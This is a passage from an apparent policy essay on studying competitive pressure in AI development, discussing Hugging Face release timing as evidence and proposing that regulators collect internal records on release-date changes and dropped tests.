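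Few noncommercial developers release frontier models, so this comparison may work better with smaller ones. Companies, universities and hobbyists all publish adapted versions of open models on Hugging Face. *Racing to Release* (2026) finds that versions published sooner tend to win more recognition there, and that versions with more direct competitors win less. That suggests developers benefit from speed, but not that they hurried. To find out whether they did, researchers would need to know who published each version, how long they worked on it and what tests they ran. As in Hill and Stein's study, they could then see whether crowded areas make companies hurry more than volunteers. They would still learn little about a race in which billions of dollars are at stake.

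### Internal records

Unlike release calendars, internal documents can show why a developer moved a date. Musk's lawsuit made emails from OpenAI's founding public, but lawsuits expose only the developers that are sued, and each side picks the passages that help its case.

A regulator could ask every large developer for the same records about each major release: the original release date, every change to it, the reason given at the time for each change, and any test that staff shortened or dropped. Researchers could remove the developers' names so that readers could judge whether a rival caused each change without knowing who owned the laboratory. Staff who expected outsiders to read their messages might stop mentioning competitors, so the request would work best for documents written before the regulator announced it. State laboratories would have to take part too, and a regulator in one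 country cannot make another country's laboratories hand over their files.
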